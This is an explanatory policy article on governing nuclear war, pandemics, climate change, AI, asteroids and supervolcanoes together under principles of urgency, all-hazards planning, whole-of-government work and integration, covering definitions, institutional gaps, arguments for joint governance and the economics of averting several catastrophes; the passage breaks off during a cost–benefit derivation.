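# Policy principles for governing global catastrophic risk as a whole: urgency, all-hazards, whole-of-government and integration

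## What are global catastrophic risks, and how do governments handle them now?

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events severe enough to seriously harm or set back human civilization worldwide. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, dangerous artificial intelligence (AI), asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or, in wider definitions, of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most governments deal with these dangers separately, through different treaties, ministries and budgets. Over the past two decades, a small body of policy work has argued for governing them together under four principles: urgency, an all-hazards approach, a whole-of-government approach, and integration into ordinary policy.

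### Definitions in law and in scholarship

U.S. law defines both global catastrophic risk and existential risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), ordered a federal assessment of these risks. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk as only the potential for human extinction, and neither definition includes a numerical threshold.

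The wording changed as the bill went through Congress. In June 2022, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) still referred to events that could "harm, set back, or destroy" civilization. The drafters also broadened the description of a catastrophic threat. The June text required serious harm to civilization at the global scale, its destruction, or extinction, while the enacted text also covers threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". Read literally, that would include a collapse of the American power grid that affected no other country. An emergency agency may find this breadth useful, but it blurs the line between a national disaster and a global one.

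Scholars have mostly defined the threshold for a global catastrophe by the number of deaths. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes three such thresholds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set theirs at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that funds work on these risks, proposed the death of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed the death of a quarter of the population, or about 2 billion people today, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

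These figures differ by a factor of two hundred, and Sundaram and Mani call the first two arbitrary. Kemp's group chose theirs to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those, like the Black Death, that humanity has already lived through. Some policy circles have taken up the higher figure, and T20 Brasil, the think-tank forum attached to the G20 group of major economies, used it in a brief on the subject, but most of the field still works with 10%.

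The choice of threshold determines which past events count as precedents. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people by the lower count that Sundaram and Mani give and as many as 20 million by the higher, so whether it meets the oldest threshold depends on the count used, and it falls far short of the other two. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at most 100 million people, or 5.4% of the population of the time, so it also falls short of the 10% threshold. Anyone who adopts that threshold has almost no historical cases to learn from. For a ministry deciding what to plan for, though, the exact threshold matters less than the debate over it suggests, because a pathogen that might kill 3% of humanity calls for much the same laboratories, vaccines and hospital plans as one that might kill 12%.

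The disagreement over existential risk is more substantive. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as a threat to "humanity's long term potential", and Bostrom's earlier definition also includes outcomes that people survive. A worldwide collapse from which the survivors never rebuilt would be existential under both definitions but only catastrophic under American law.

### Hazard, vulnerability, driver and resilience

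Four more terms recur throughout the policy literature, and nuclear war can illustrate them all. A hazard is an event that can cause harm, in this case the exchange of weapons. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight, and harvests would fail even in countries that no missile had hit. How many people starved would depend on vulnerability, meaning the weaknesses that turn a hazard into a catastrophe. A country that buys most of its grain from a few exporters has a serious vulnerability. A driver is a background condition that raises several risks at once. Great-power rivalry, for example, makes nuclear war more likely and also makes it harder for states to cooperate on disease or AI. *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (Sepasspour, 2023) lists geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement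 as drivers that the various threats share. Resilience is the ability to withstand a shock, keep essential services going and recover. Here that would mean having food stocks, rationing plans and farmers who can switch crops quickly.

Disaster researchers often compress the first two terms into an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability

There are no agreed units for either quantity, so the equation can guide thinking about risk but cannot be used to calculate it. Because the two quantities are multiplied, reducing either one reduces the risk. A small country that can do nothing to prevent a nuclear war can still cut its own risk by making its food supply less fragile. The equation also shows why a hazard's importance depends on more than its size. Sundaram and Mani describe research on volcanic "pinch points", where shipping lanes, submarine cables and other global systems crowd together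 near a volcano. An eruption there could do worldwide damage even if it were far smaller than a supervolcano's.

### Who is responsible today

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) is the widest survey of international responsibility for these hazards. Rhodes and Kemp first wrote the chapter as a report for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2019. For each hazard, they list the relevant treaties, organizations and expert networks, and then the gaps. The table gives their findings for six hazards, as of 2019.

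| Hazard | Main international arrangements | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Non-Proliferation Treaty; International Atomic Energy Agency; UN Security Council; US–Russian agreements | Disarmament by the nuclear powers; preparation for the aftermath of a large war |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | World Health Organization (WHO) and its International Health Regulations; Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention | Verification of the weapons ban; national capacity to contain outbreaks |
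| Extreme climate change | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change; Paris Agreement | Tipping points; catastrophic warming; limits on fossil fuel extraction |
| AI | Voluntary principles, company self-regulation and expert groups | Advanced AI; autonomous weapons; cyberwarfare |
| Asteroid impact | UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space; a warning network and a mission-planning group | Preparedness and response if an object does strike |
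| Supervolcanic eruption | Scientific associations and volcano observatories | No organization with a mandate; uneven monitoring; almost no preparedness |

Many laws cover some hazards, while very few cover others. Rhodes and Kemp doubt how well the law works even for the hazards it covers most heavily. In 2019, for example, the ban on biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no means of verification, while the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had around 500 staff, a budget of about €70 million and a system of inspections. The weakness in nuclear law is enforcement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to eventual disarmament, but enforcement falls to the Security Council, where the same five states hold vetoes. Sundaram and Mani point out that the council has never used its powers to enforce the disarmament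 commitment.

Climate change, by contrast, has plenty of institutions, but they focus on mid-range outcomes. Negotiators built the climate treaties around expected warming and its gradual effects. Rhodes and Kemp found no mechanism in the main agreements for responding rapidly to an approaching tipping point or recovering from an unforeseen climate catastrophe.

The amount of governance a risk receives also doesn't match the danger it poses. By the estimates that Rhodes and Kemp use, a supervolcano erupts about once in 17,000 years, while a globally catastrophic asteroid arrives about once in several hundred thousand. Yet asteroids have a UN committee, a warning network and a group of space agencies planning deflection missions, while supervolcanoes have only scientific societies. Part of the reason is that engineers can hope to deflect an asteroid, but nobody can stop an eruption. That makes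 it more important to prepare for an eruption, and this preparation is missing.

Perhaps Rhodes and Kemp's most useful finding is that when prevention fails, the specialist bodies leave most of the response to the general disaster system. This applies to asteroids, eruptions, nuclear war and risks that nobody has yet identified. At the international level, that system centres on the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the Sendai Framework, a non-binding agreement that runs from 2015 to 2030. Both concentrate on natural disasters of ordinary size, so several regimes depend on the same system for catastrophes its designers never meant it to handle. Rhodes and Kemp also found that no central body has the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophic risks or to look ahead for new ones, and that the governance of vulnerabilities is far less developed than that of hazards.

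Responsibility within governments looks similarly divided. The list of officials whom the 2022 Act brings into the American assessment shows roughly which agency handles which risk. The Department of Energy handles nuclear security, Health and Human Services handles pandemic preparedness, NASA handles asteroids, and the Geological Survey handles volcanoes. The list has sixteen such entries, several covering more than one office, followed by "other stakeholders". Other countries may leave the largest risks out of their planning altogether. Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025), in *New government document on hazards*, praised a draft New Zealand briefing for its treatment of earthquakes, tsunamis and solar storms, but noted that it omitted AI and any catastrophe that would block sunlight.

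Covid-19 was the hardest recent test of this arrangement. WHO could declare an emergency and issue recommendations, but it could not enforce them. Sundaram and Mani conclude that countries acted more or less independently. Many had only partly applied the International Health Regulations, even though these are legally binding.

### What has changed since 2019

Rhodes and Kemp's map needs several corrections. Asteroid defence has improved most. In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed an asteroid's course, the first successful test of deflection. Two years later astronomers found 2024 YR4, an object whose chance of hitting the Earth rose above 1%, the threshold at which the International Asteroid Warning Network acts. The network alerted governments and organized further observations, which had ruled out the danger by April 2025. The episode tested detection and communication, but not the response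 to an actual impact.

Nuclear arms control has weakened. The United States and Russia, which own well over 90% of the world's warheads, withdrew from one bilateral treaty after another. By May 2025, only New START remained, according to Sundaram and Mani, and it was due to expire in February 2026.

Governments have a mixed record on biological risk. They amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and in April 2025, after more than three years of talks, WHO's member states agreed on the text of a pandemic agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has worked less well. In 2022 Russia, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, accused Ukraine and the United States of violations and became the first state to take a formal complaint under the convention to the council. The council rejected Russia's draft resolution for an investigation, largely for lack of evidence, and the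 convention still had no inspectors who could have established the facts.

The entry for AI also needs updating. In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp called the development of human-level systems ungoverned and thought a UN agreement on autonomous weapons unlikely. The European Union's AI Act has since entered into force, in 2024, while UN talks on autonomous weapons have continued without producing a binding treaty. Sundaram and Mani cite a 2023 review that sorted the many proposals for new institutions into seven types, from scientific panels to bodies that would enforce restrictions. In 2025 Sundaram and Mani still named AI first among the remaining gaps.

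The general disaster system has at least begun to examine global catastrophic risk. UNDRR's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) directly addresses the drivers of global and existential catastrophes, and the office also commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review. There has been less progress on climate tipping points. The World Academy of Art and Science, summarizing the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, notes that the world has a coordinated response to asteroids but nothing comparable for tipping points, which are the higher risk.

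### The four principles and their origins

Urgency means that governments should act on catastrophic risk now, before a disaster forces them to. Its advocates argue that defences take years to build and that some catastrophes would leave nobody able to learn from them. The principle comes from policy work on catastrophic risk. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, made an early case for it in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Global catastrophic risk*, he singled out such events on cost–benefit grounds because they could endanger humanity's survival. CSER's *Managing global catastrophic risks*, the Cambridge policy series of 2019, brought the argument to civil servants. It argues that some political systems may need structural reform before they reward long-term thinking, but that officials can make progress without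 waiting for it.

An all-hazards approach means planning for the full range of hazards together, based on the consequences and required capabilities they have in common. A food reserve, for instance, would help after a nuclear war, a large asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, since all three can darken the sky and ruin harvests. Emergency planners have long applied this approach to floods, fires and industrial accidents. Rumtin Sepasspour, a former official in the Australian prime minister's department, extended it to global catastrophes in a 2023 report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank.

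The third principle, a whole-of-government approach, comes from public administration. It means that all relevant departments and levels of government work together under shared goals and clear leadership. In a pandemic, for example, local authorities and the health, transport, education and finance ministries would all follow one plan. Officials also use the phrase for problems that cross departmental lines but are not catastrophic.

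Integration means assessing catastrophic risks together and accounting for them in ordinary laws, budgets and plans. For example, a finance ministry could test its budget against a year of failed harvests. Calls for integration come mainly from catastrophic-risk policy work, but there is a precedent in climate policy. Rhodes and Kemp describe UN agencies trying to include climate adaptation in their regular projects. The European Leadership Network's policy handbook *How to save the world* (2025) similarly calls for a systemic international approach because the risks are connected.

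The four principles have no known common author. The most likely candidate is Global Shield, an advocacy organization that Sepasspour co-founded. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.32 million through its *Global Shield Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* grants, for work that focused at first on the United States and Australia. But Global Shield's Australian branch named only the all-hazards approach when it introduced itself to the government in its *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs’ Consultation on the Exposure Draft* (2026).

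## Why govern such different risks as one problem?

The four principles all assume that a government gains something by treating nuclear war, pandemics, dangerous AI and supervolcanoes as one problem. This isn't obvious, because a volcanologist and an arms-control negotiator share almost no expertise. Advocates offer five arguments, based on shared causes, shared damage, chain reactions, the need to compare risks, and hazards that nobody has foreseen. Some of these arguments justify only joint analysis, in which one team studies the risks side by side and each department then acts as before. Others justify joint governance, in which somebody has the authority and money to act on several risks at once.

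### Shared drivers

In his November 2023 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Sepasspour argued that nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, advanced technologies and space weather (solar storms that can damage satellites and power grids) only seem fundamentally different. They share drivers, he wrote, and governments face similar difficulties in tackling them.

The argument for governing these risks together depends on three premises: a single background condition raises several risks, a government can change that condition, and departments that each look after one hazard are likely to neglect it. Great-power rivalry clearly satisfies the first premise. It gives states a reason to keep nuclear arsenals, and *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) attributes the race to build ever more powerful AI largely to economic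 and geopolitical pressures. A settlement that eased the rivalry could lower both risks, but a nuclear agency would count only the reduction in nuclear risk.

The second premise is weaker. Sepasspour's drivers also include economic growth, which no government is likely to give up, and technological advancement, which can reduce risk as well as raise it, since the biology that might produce an engineered pathogen also produces vaccines. The drivers don't cover every hazard either. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the American research organization RAND, carried out the study that the 2022 Act had ordered, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. They expect human activity to raise the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change over the next decade, but they expect the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant or fall. None of Sepasspour's drivers makes a volcano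 more likely to erupt, although all of them can affect how many people an eruption would hurt.

### Shared critical systems

A catastrophe becomes global by breaking something that people everywhere depend on. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, built a classification on this idea, and it supplies the most detailed argument for looking at unlike hazards together. They split every scenario into three parts:

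- **A critical system** is one whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples run from the water cycle and the human body to the food supply and the electricity network.
- **A global spread mechanism** carries the failure around the world. Without one, a regional crop failure stays regional.
- **A prevention or mitigation failure** explains why nobody stopped the first two. It can lie with individuals, with institutions or with the international system.

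The first example is a large asteroid impact. The critical system is food, because the impact throws up dust that blocks sunlight long enough to ruin harvests. The spread mechanism is the atmosphere, which carries the dust to countries far from the crater. The failures are the lack of technology to deflect the asteroid and the lack of a way to feed people through the dark years that follow.

In a pandemic that starts with a laboratory accident, the pathogen attacks the human body directly, so the critical system is anatomical. The pathogen spreads by copying itself and by travelling with infected people through airports to other continents, and air and water may carry it too. Failures can occur at all three levels: a technician misjudges the danger, the laboratory has too few staff or the wrong incentives, and no international body monitors or enforces safety standards.

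These two scenarios have little in common, but the classification becomes more useful when it covers more scenarios. Avin and colleagues mapped eight and found that a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war share an effect with the asteroid, the loss of sunlight. UNDRR cites estimates that a volcanic winter could reduce the food intake of 1 billion to 2.9 billion people, and that up to 5 billion might starve after a nuclear war. A ministry that studied only asteroids might reasonably spend its whole budget on telescopes and deflection. If it studied all three hazards, it would have a much stronger reason to research foods that grow without sunlight, which is the example Avin and colleagues use.

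Avin and colleagues caution that a policy that helps against several risks doesn't automatically deserve priority, because its cost and effectiveness still matter, as does the probability of each risk. Their classification also produces several clusters of risks rather than a single group. Besides sunlight, they point to the spread of dangerous technologies, life under restrictions on human contact, and the protection of critical digital systems. Each of these matters for some hazards and not for others, so a food reserve, for example, does nothing to stop a computer worm.

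### Risks that trigger or worsen one another

Plans made separately for each risk usually assume that everything else still works. The health ministry's pandemic plan relies on electricity, which the energy ministry's plan relies on healthy engineers to supply. If one catastrophe can cause another, or make it harder to survive, each department will underestimate the risk it manages, and several plans may fail together.

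The simplest chain runs from a war between states to a nuclear exchange and then to nuclear winter. Climate change works more slowly. UNDRR describes it as an amplifier that disrupts food supplies, wears down infrastructure, makes pandemics more likely and leaves societies with less to spend on unrelated dangers. *Systemic cascading and compound risks*, from ALLFED, a group that works on feeding people after global disasters, claims more broadly that most catastrophic risks threaten to set off others.

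Arnscheidt and colleagues add the idea of latent risk, which stays dormant under present conditions and becomes active under others. Their example is stratospheric aerosol injection, the proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If the injections stopped suddenly, the planet would warm quickly. A country that relied on them would therefore have a new reason to fear any war or pandemic that could interrupt them.

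It is harder to say how common such escalation might be. UNDRR and its partners surveyed experts on which of 302 catalogued hazards could grow into a global catastrophe, and used 254 responses. Ten hazards stood out, but the support for each was thin. Agreement on armed conflict, for example, was unanimous but came from just 26 respondents. The list included harmful algal blooms but not asteroids. Planners can use the survey as a prompt to look for connections, but it would be a poor basis for ranking hazards.

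### How AI crosses domains

Respondents to the same survey also named AI as a driver of other risks, and work from 2025 and 2026 describes how it could drive them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) groups novel pathogens, automated attacks on infrastructure and autonomous weapons together as misuse, meaning harm that people do with AI. One general-purpose model can help with several of these, which is unusual, since a uranium centrifuge, for example, is of no use for making a virus.

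In biology, AI can supply expertise and speed up research. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes gains at several stages of the cycle in which researchers design a molecule or organism, build it, test it and learn from the result. Scientists have already used AI to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, to treat resistant infections, but the ability to design working viruses could also be misused. Willis and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues directed a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules, and it produced candidate chemical weapons. This bears only indirectly on pandemics, because poisons don't reproduce. Willis and colleagues also stress that a person with a design still needs the equipment and skill to make it.

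The cyber route is more direct, because an AI system can carry out much of an attack itself. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that the model Claude Mythos Preview could beat a small, weakly defended test network, and later models have beaten much harder ones. A successful attack on hospitals or power plants would weaken a country's defence against other hazards. If hospitals were attacked during a pandemic, for example, doctors would lose patient records when they most needed them.

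Willis and colleagues describe three routes to nuclear war. The least likely is that a badly designed system inside nuclear command and control launches a weapon without any human intending it. More plausibly, a leader could retaliate after a decision-support system wrongly reports an incoming strike, or a government could strike first because it believes its sensors and AI can find and destroy all of a rival's weapons. Even if the technology doesn't work, a leader who trusts it too much could order that first strike.

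The routes can also combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI race raises geopolitical tension and an authoritarian regime then uses AI to hack an autonomous weapons system. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but it would be hard to say which existing ministry should plan for it. Researchers have begun to organize around such overlaps. Cyberbiosecurity, for example, covers both computer and biological risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* produced separate workshop memos on AI's links with nuclear, biological, cyber and military risk between June 2025 and March 2026, followed by a joint final report in May 2026.

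In 2024 Willis and colleagues found inadequate evidence that AI would turn these dangers into global catastrophes within the period they studied. They also expected AI to help people detect and manage pandemics, asteroids and climate change. AI systems have improved so much since then that the first judgement needs revisiting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 experts, reports the view that AI raises tail risk, the chance of a rare and extreme outcome, by helping novices with cyber and weapons work. Most estimates of that chance still come from expert opinion. The evidence that AI can now do dangerous things in several fields is much stronger than the evidence for any particular probability of catastrophe.

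### Setting priorities

A government has a limited budget, and each specialist agency argues for its own hazard. Unless somebody looks at the hazards together, spending will follow habit and lobbying. Baum and Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, have therefore proposed an integrated assessment, a single study of all the risks to answer questions about them as a whole.

Comparing volcanoes and asteroids is useful even with imperfect data. Willis and colleagues estimate that supereruptions occur about once every 15,000 years and impacts that devastate the whole globe about once every 10 million, making supereruptions nearly 700 times as frequent. Rhodes and Kemp's figures imply a ratio of only a few tens, but in both cases supereruptions, the neglected risk, are much more frequent.

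Frequency isn't the only consideration in setting a budget, because a government might sensibly spend more on the rarer hazard if it could do more about it. But it has to compare the two hazards before it can make that decision.

### Hazards that nobody has named

The last argument is that a future catastrophe may come from a source that no department has anticipated. No plan for a specific hazard would cover it, but capacities that don't depend on the cause might still help, such as backup communications, stored food or a practised chain of command.

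There is some evidence that official lists miss important hazards. UNDRR's catalogue of 302 hazards had no entry for climate change as a whole or for AI, as the survey's respondents pointed out. UNDRR responded by looking for traits that escalating hazards share, such as exponential growth, global reach and the erosion of trust, so that governments could prepare for unknown hazards with the same traits.

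Governments can look for new hazards before they arrive, so general capacity is not the only defence against the unknown, though advocates sometimes present it that way. Avin and colleagues suggest working through untried combinations of critical systems and spread mechanisms, but concede that even an exhaustive search would not rule out surprises. General plans may also handle the worst hazards badly, because one of the traits on UNDRR's list is the ability to bypass established response and recovery systems.

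### Are the risks too different?

The obvious objection is that the differences between these risks matter more than the similarities, and the 2024 findings of Willis and colleagues give it considerable support.

| Risk | Likelihood | Evidence | Main ways to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Safer systems; a pause in development |
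| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation | Deflection or disruption in space |
| Nuclear war | For this century, from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Lower tensions; fewer and less powerful weapons |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Robust near-term forecasts; doubt about later decades and tipping points | Lower greenhouse gas emissions |
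| Pandemic | Rising for natural pandemics | Strong for natural pandemics, little for accidental or engineered ones | Less habitat encroachment; safer laboratories; vaccination |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen; limited on when, where and with what global effect | None that is credible |

The risks also differ in who would have to act. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite figures showing that nine states own nuclear weapons and that 78 companies and state bodies account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, whereas nobody is responsible for a volcano. Even AI and nuclear weapons, which commentators often compare, call for different controls, because the inspections used to count warheads would do little to stop an AI model from spreading. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials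 and complex infrastructure, while an AI model spreads cheaply once released.

Uneven evidence is a problem for any common ranking of these risks. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) finds that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. It also finds that experts often don't know whether a proposed measure, such as cutting arsenals, would make things better or worse. Listing such an estimate beside the return period of asteroid impacts would make it look far more reliable than it is.

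There is also disagreement over which risks belong on the list. *Global Existential Risks*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, reads the RAND study as treating climate risks as local and regional, not global. That is a fair reading of what the study says about 2°C of warming. But Willis and colleagues also say that warming above 4°C, though improbable, could be catastrophic, and a study of catastrophic risk should include improbable cases.

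One reply is that if different causes ruled out joint policy, they would also rule out AI policy and pandemic policy. *Dark Speculation* (2025) separates AI catastrophes into types such as grid failure, novel pathogens and military escalation, each with its own causes and perhaps its own pattern of losses. Avin and colleagues similarly argue that a pandemic that begins with poor veterinary surveillance calls for different prevention from one that begins in a laboratory. Governments often group unlike things, and a grouping is good if it serves some purpose.

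The risks differ more in how to prevent them than in how to respond to them. The preventive measures in the last column of the table have almost nothing in common from one row to the next. The RAND study's options for response and recovery overlap much more. Evacuation appears for asteroids, nuclear war and supervolcanoes, and plans to sustain the survivors also recur. AI is the exception, because the study contains no response for outcomes that could not be specified. The differences between the risks are therefore a good reason to leave prevention with specialists, but a much weaker reason to have six separate plans for feeding people.

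### Does the label add anything?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still ask why anyone needs the phrase "global catastrophic risk". The health ministry can build better laboratories and the foreign ministry can negotiate arms control, if those are good ideas.

This is right about many policies. *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sepasspour's 2023 report for Baum and Barrett's institute, distinguishes overarching policy, which manages the risks as a set, from cross-cutting policy, which addresses a particular issue relevant to several of them. The cross-cutting areas include foreign policy, defence, finance, infrastructure, health, technology and culture. These cover most of what a government does, so the label is too broad to help an official decide what to do.

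Governing these risks together makes a difference when the benefits of a measure fall across several departments. Suppose, with invented figures, that an emergency food programme costs $10 billion and has an expected benefit of $4 billion against nuclear war, $4 billion against eruptions and $4 billion against asteroids. A department responsible for only one of these risks would see a $6 billion loss and reject the programme, even though its total benefit exceeds its cost by $2 billion. This assumes that the benefits simply add up, which the economics of joint choice gives some reason to doubt, but someone still has to be in a position to consider them together.

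### The systemic-risk alternative

Scholars of systemic risk make the opposite criticism, that the approach is not integrated enough because it still begins with a list of hazards. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that humanity faces global catastrophic risk, in the singular, and that hazards are only one contribution to it. They study the "global system", the worldwide network of economic, political and cultural relations and the materials that flow through it. They treat it as a complex adaptive system, whose behaviour arises from countless local interactions and can't be predicted from the parts. A jet engine, by contrast, is merely complicated, because an engineer who understands its components can work out what the whole will do.

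Their framework has four elements: hazards, vulnerability, latent risk and amplification. Amplification occurs when a hazard does far more damage than its direct impact. They illustrate this with a ball resting in a valley. After a small push the ball rolls back, but a large enough push sends it over the ridge, and it keeps rolling without further help. A single container ship, the *Ever Given*, cost billions of dollars in lost trade when it blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. Similarly, when food prices jump, governments that restrict trade to protect their own people usually push prices higher still.

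Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world has become more vulnerable to large shocks even as it has become better at absorbing small ones. They borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all do. Annual air passenger numbers doubled from 2 billion to 4 billion between 2000 and 2019, and food production has come to rely on a few staple grains and a few dominant companies and countries. Companies and states gain short-term efficiency from these links and dependencies, but nobody holds them responsible for the resilience they give up. A list of hazards would miss this problem, because dependence on three exporters, for example, is not itself a hazard.

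The approach has serious difficulties, several of which Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can know the full state of the global system. Talk of systems can hide the responsibility of particular companies and governments. Any institution created to manage the complexity becomes part of it and may make matters worse. They also note that this research contains little about nuclear weapons, pandemics or advanced AI. *The polycrisis and the uncertainty possibility space* (2025) suggests that understanding the mechanisms of polycrisis, the entanglement of several global crises, may be less of a challenge than turning that understanding into something policymakers can use. Officials know roughly how to write a pandemic plan, but it is much less clear what a plan for a feedback loop would contain.

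The most developed attempt at practical guidance comes from the Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment (ASRA), a network of experts established in 2023. Richardson, Hendel-Blackford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Just and Effective Systemic Risk Governance*, set out its one overarching principle, which is to build the capacity for systemic risk assessment and response and to use it wherever people make decisions about the future of life on Earth. Ten operating principles follow:

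1. universal responsibility
2. the sanctity of non-human life and its interdependence with human life
3. justice
4. individual and collective agency
5. complexity
6. uncertainty
7. attention to every scale, from local to planetary
8. multiple ways of knowing
9. compassion
10. transformation

The overarching principle is close to what catastrophic-risk advocates mean by integration. The rest mostly concern values and who should take part, whereas urgency, all-hazards planning, whole-of-government work and integration concern timing and how government is organised, so a minister could accept all ten and still not know which department should lead in a pandemic.

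Richardson and colleagues would probably not regard that as a defect. They argue that specific, measurable targets suit narrow projects but not the transformation of whole systems, and they call their principles "hypotheses not truths". ASRA's members tried the principles in eight pilots in 2024, on subjects from wastewater testing to food security in a São Paulo slum. The pilots pointed to a need for plain language and closer links between assessment and response, and showed that governance was split too narrowly by sector. These lessons concern how to work with the principles, and the pilots don't establish whether the principles reduce risk.

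The two camps disagree less about institutions than about theory. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend central risk offices that would take responsibility for catastrophic risk, assess it comprehensively and plan responses under democratic control. An all-hazards advocate could support that. The systemic scholars would mainly broaden what the offices study to include grain markets and shipping hubs as well as pathogens and warheads.

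### When joint governance makes sense

Joint governance requires more of departments than joint analysis does, because they have to give up some control. That loss of control is worthwhile where joint governance would lead to action that no department would take, or take properly, by itself.

Shared critical systems pass this test, most clearly the food programme, but also backup power and communications. Unknown hazards pass it too, because no agency is naturally responsible for a general capacity, and no specialist agency will pay for protection against a danger outside its field. Both arguments support joint governance of resilience, response and recovery, but neither supports taking asteroid deflection away from NASA.

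The need to set priorities among risks justifies only analysing them jointly. Cabinets and finance ministries can already move money between departments, but they lack a comparison of the risks that is good enough to act on. A small team of analysts could supply one without controlling any department's budget. The fact that some risks share drivers, such as great-power rivalry, supports much the same conclusion. Foreign ministries already deal with that rivalry, and a joint study could show them that an agreement has benefits beyond reducing nuclear risk. A new authority over shared drivers would have to govern nearly everything.

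Interactions between risks call for joint governance of the risks that interact, not of all risks together. For example, a body should be responsible for the use of AI in nuclear command. It needs weapons officers and people who test AI models, but not volcanologists.

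## Does preventing one catastrophe change what it is worth paying to prevent another?

Ordinary cost–benefit analysis judges projects one at a time. An analyst recommends a flood barrier if the damage it would prevent exceeds the cost of building it, regardless of whether the government also builds a hospital in another town. This works because the barrier is too small to change how rich the country is or whether its people will be alive to benefit. Measures against global catastrophe may change both, in which case the value of one measure depends on which others the government adopts.

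### Two risks of extinction

Suppose humanity faces two independent extinction risks this century, one of 10% and one of 20%. It survives only if it escapes both, so its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Removing the 10% risk alone raises that to 80%, a gain of 8 points. Removing the 20% risk alone raises it to 90%, a gain of 18 points. Removing both gains 28 points, 2 more than the sum of the separate gains. The excess is the product of the two risks, 0.1 × 0.2.

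The separate gains add up to less than the combined gain because, in a fifth of the cases where the first project prevents a catastrophe, the second risk kills everyone anyway. Each project is therefore worth more if the other goes ahead. If removing the 10% risk cost the equivalent of a 9-point increase in the chance of survival, an analyst would reject the project on its own but accept it if the other were certain to go ahead.

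The effect almost disappears when the risks are small. If the risks are 0.1% and 0.2%, removing only the first gains 0.0998 percentage points, removing only the second gains 0.1998, and removing both gains 0.2998. The joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 0.0002 points, which is less than a thousandth of the joint gain. No estimate of extinction risk is anywhere near that precise.

### Catastrophes that leave people poorer

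Preventing one catastrophe can also make it less valuable to prevent another. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) found this effect for disasters that society survives but that reduce its consumption.

Martin and Pindyck's simplest example has two catastrophes that will certainly strike at some future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, so the two together would leave a quarter of it. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it. If there were only one catastrophe, society would pay up to 33%. If it faced both, it would pay up to 40% to avert just one, because a loss hurts more when people are already poor. It would pay up to 60% to avert both, less than the 80% that two separate payments of 40% would total.

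Suppose that averting either catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Both projects pass the usual test, since each is worth 40%. But once society has averted one, averting the other is worth only 33%, because it is the only catastrophe left, so the best plan is to avert one and accept the other.

### The decision rule

In the full model, each type of catastrophe strikes at random, with a fixed average frequency and independently of the other types. Catastrophes can recur, and each one permanently removes a random share of consumption, which otherwise grows at a steady rate. Society discounts the future at a constant rate. The number η (eta) represents society's aversion to risk and sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At η = 2, for example, halving people's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them. Economists who study financial markets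 and growth usually put η between 2 and 5.

A planner needs two figures for each catastrophe. The first, w, is the willingness to pay to eliminate it for good while all the others remain. The second, τ (tau), is the actual cost, expressed as a permanent tax on consumption. Martin and Pindyck convert these into a benefit B and a cost K, both measured in utility:

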